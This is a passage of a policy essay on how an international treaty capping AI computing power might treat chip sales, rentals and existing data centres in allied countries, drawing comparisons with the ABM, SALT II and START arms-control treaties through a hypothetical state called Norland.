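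The ABM Treaty banned transfers, with no exception for allies. Under a similar rule, Norland could not sell the chips, so it would have 10 million to use. But the ally could buy 2 million chips from another country and rent them to Norland, which could then use 12 million without having transferred any.

This gap would matter because American companies design most AI chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced processors in them. A chip could go from Taiwan to a European data centre without entering the United States. To cover such cases, American export law also controls some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A treaty would need a similar rule or a direct restriction on rental.

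Under a general non-circumvention clause like SALT II's, which did not define circumvention, Norland's rival would argue that the sale and the rental were one scheme and that Norland could lawfully use only 10 million chips. Norland would reply that the chips belonged to its ally, which could rent them to anyone, and that Norland could use 12 million.

The rival would have a better case than Moscow had against the Trident sales, because Norland would keep using the chips it had sold, whereas Britain commanded its own submarines. The arrangement is closer to putting surplus submarines under an ally's flag while continuing to command them, which SALT II would have prohibited on any reading. Norland's position would improve if the ally rented chips to many customers besides Norland's companies. In either case, unless the treaty gave someone the power to settle the dispute, Norland could go on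 using 12 million chips while the two sides argued.

Under a START-type exception, the ban applies if Norland was not already supplying the ally when the parties signed the treaty. In that case, Norland can use 10 million chips, not counting any that the ally buys elsewhere.

If Norland was already supplying the ally, the sale is probably lawful, and Norland can use 12 million chips. Since START's exception set no maximum quantity, Norland could repeat the sale and reach 14 million or more. Its rival could warn, as Moscow did in 1991, that it would withdraw if the cooperation grew, but it could not easily show a violation.

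The parties could instead exempt a set number of chips at named sites and require notice of every shipment. An exemption equal to 4 percent of the cap, the relative size of the British force under START, would cover 400,000 chips. Norland could sell that many to its ally, rent them back and buy replacements, and so have the use of 10.4 million. It would have to keep the other 1.6 million of the 2 million it wanted to sell. It could not repeat the sale, because the 400,000 would be a total and not an annual allowance.

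| Clause | Chips Norland may sell to the ally | Chips Norland can then use |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | None | 10 million |
| General non-circumvention clause | Disputed | 10 million on its rival's reading, 12 million on its own |
| START-type exception, if Norland was already supplying the ally | No limit | 12 million after one sale, 14 million after two |
| START-type exception, if it was not | None | 10 million |
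| Exception for 400,000 chips, with notification | 400,000 | 10.4 million |

The table assumes that all the ally's chips come from Norland. If the ally could also buy 2 million chips elsewhere and rent them to Norland, Norland could use 2 million more in every row unless the treaty limited rental. A rule that counted rented chips toward the user's cap would limit Norland to 10 million chips under all four clauses. It would also remove Norland's reason to sell chips and rent them back, though the ally could still use the chips itself.

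### Where chips differ from missiles

The phrase "patterns of cooperation" would cover much more under a limit on AI computing power than it did in START, because chips have civilian uses. The United States had only one partner under START's exception, but it sells chips and cloud services to companies in many countries. Its pattern of cooperation with each country could include the computers used by banks and hospitals.

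A total ban on transfers would also do wider damage under an AI treaty than under START. Stopping the supply of Trident would have hurt one country's nuclear force, but stopping the supply of AI chips would affect businesses throughout an ally's economy. Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring chips to destroying them, partly because they want to keep safe uses of existing AI available. A treaty that simply capped the number of chips would treat a chip that reads medical scans the same as one that trains a frontier model.

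Companies own most AI chips and choose where to put them. Britain received missiles only when both governments wanted the transfer, but a company might build abroad for purely commercial reasons. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, which is more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled. If a cap stopped Norland's companies from expanding at home, they would have a strong reason to rent from the nearest ally with spare capacity. Norland's government could truthfully say it had not planned this, so a rule that depended on the government's intentions would be of little use.

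Company ownership also makes it harder to decide whose chips they are. American export rules often depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Norland's treaty could do the same, but a company could then sell a data centre to an allied investor and rent it back without moving any chips. When people use chips over a network, neither ownership nor physical transfer determines who benefits.

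Chips also become obsolete much faster than missiles. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes rapid growth in both the speed and the memory performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips. An exemption for particular chips would therefore matter less as those chips became outdated, but an exemption for the supply relationship could cover more computing power over time even if the number of chips stayed the same.

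A fixed quantity would have to be set in units of computing power rather than chips, because chips differ in speed. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by Epoch AI's measure. If Norland's ally replaced 400,000 H100s with the same number of TPUv7s, it would have the computing power of 920,000 H100s.

The largest difference from strategic arms is that people can use chips remotely. A shipment of 2 million chips would be hard to hide, since the chips would need roughly two gigawatts of electricity, about 200 times the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. But satellites cannot show who is using the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls assume an ability to detect both diversion through third countries and equivalent access through the cloud, but provide no way to detect either.

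A treaty could require cloud companies to share their customer records, but the records may name a subsidiary or reseller instead of the real customer. Even an honest company can struggle to apply a rule that depends on who its users are. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that when Washington restricted foreign access to two American AI models in 2026, the company that offered them could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

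An ally could also train a model on its own chips and send Norland a copy of the weights, so Norland would not have to import or rent any chips. Sending weights resembles sending blueprints, which the ABM Treaty's ban covered but START's did not.

These differences weaken the case for copying START's exception. The exception stayed small because Britain wanted only four submarines and the United States could not use the missiles it supplied to Britain. An ally with cheap electricity might want as many chips as it could get, and Norland would have good reason to supply them.

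### Whether to exempt data centres that allies already have

The best reason to exempt existing data centres is that allies would otherwise lose money because of an agreement they had not made. Companies have invested heavily in these sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a typical 100-megawatt American data centre at about $10 billion over its lifetime, and most of that value depends on the owner being able to install and replace chips. Allies that stood to lose such investments would press Washington to reject the treaty. Their objections helped end the quotas of January 2025, which would have affected them less.

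An exemption could weaken the limit only slightly at first. If three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and less than 5 percent is in the European Union, exempting Europe's existing data centres would add little to the computing power a capped United States could use. Inspectors could also check a closed list of sites more easily than open-ended cooperation between allies. If the exemption covered only the chips already at those sites, most of it would disappear within a few years.

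The main argument against an exemption is that companies can build data centres faster than governments negotiate treaties. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and had an estimated 100,000 in operation by December. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average time from approval to first operation at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the United States, whereas the START talks took nine years. If a treaty exempted everything that existed when the parties signed it, both sides would have an incentive to send as many chips as they could to allied countries while they negotiated.

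An earlier cutoff date, such as the day the talks began, would reduce this incentive. It would also cause disputes over half-finished sites, especially in the Gulf, where much of the planned capacity does not yet exist. The United States could describe its Gulf agreements as an existing pattern of cooperation even though most of the chips had not yet arrived. China would have as much reason to object as Moscow had to object to unspecified future weapons for Britain.

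China might also gain more from a reciprocal exception than the Soviet Union, which declared in 1991 that it had no patterns of cooperation to exempt. Chinese companies probably keep most of their own chips in China, but they also rent computing power abroad. If a treaty protected both sides' existing arrangements, China could claim that these rentals were covered, including some that BIS is now trying to restrict. Washington would have to decide whether protecting its allies' data centres was worth giving China grounds for that claim.

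An exemption is easier to justify when the ally uses the data centre for its own purposes than when the capped state rents it. The parties could therefore exempt a fixed amount of computing power at listed sites and count anything the capped state rents there toward its own cap. Existing sites could then keep serving local customers, and the capped state would gain nothing by sending those sites more chips. This would work only if the site owners let inspectors see who their customers were, and an ally that had not signed the treaty would have no duty to require this.

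Allies would probably also dislike the fixed amount, because it would stop their data centres from growing while demand for AI rose, and because two other countries would have set it by treaty.
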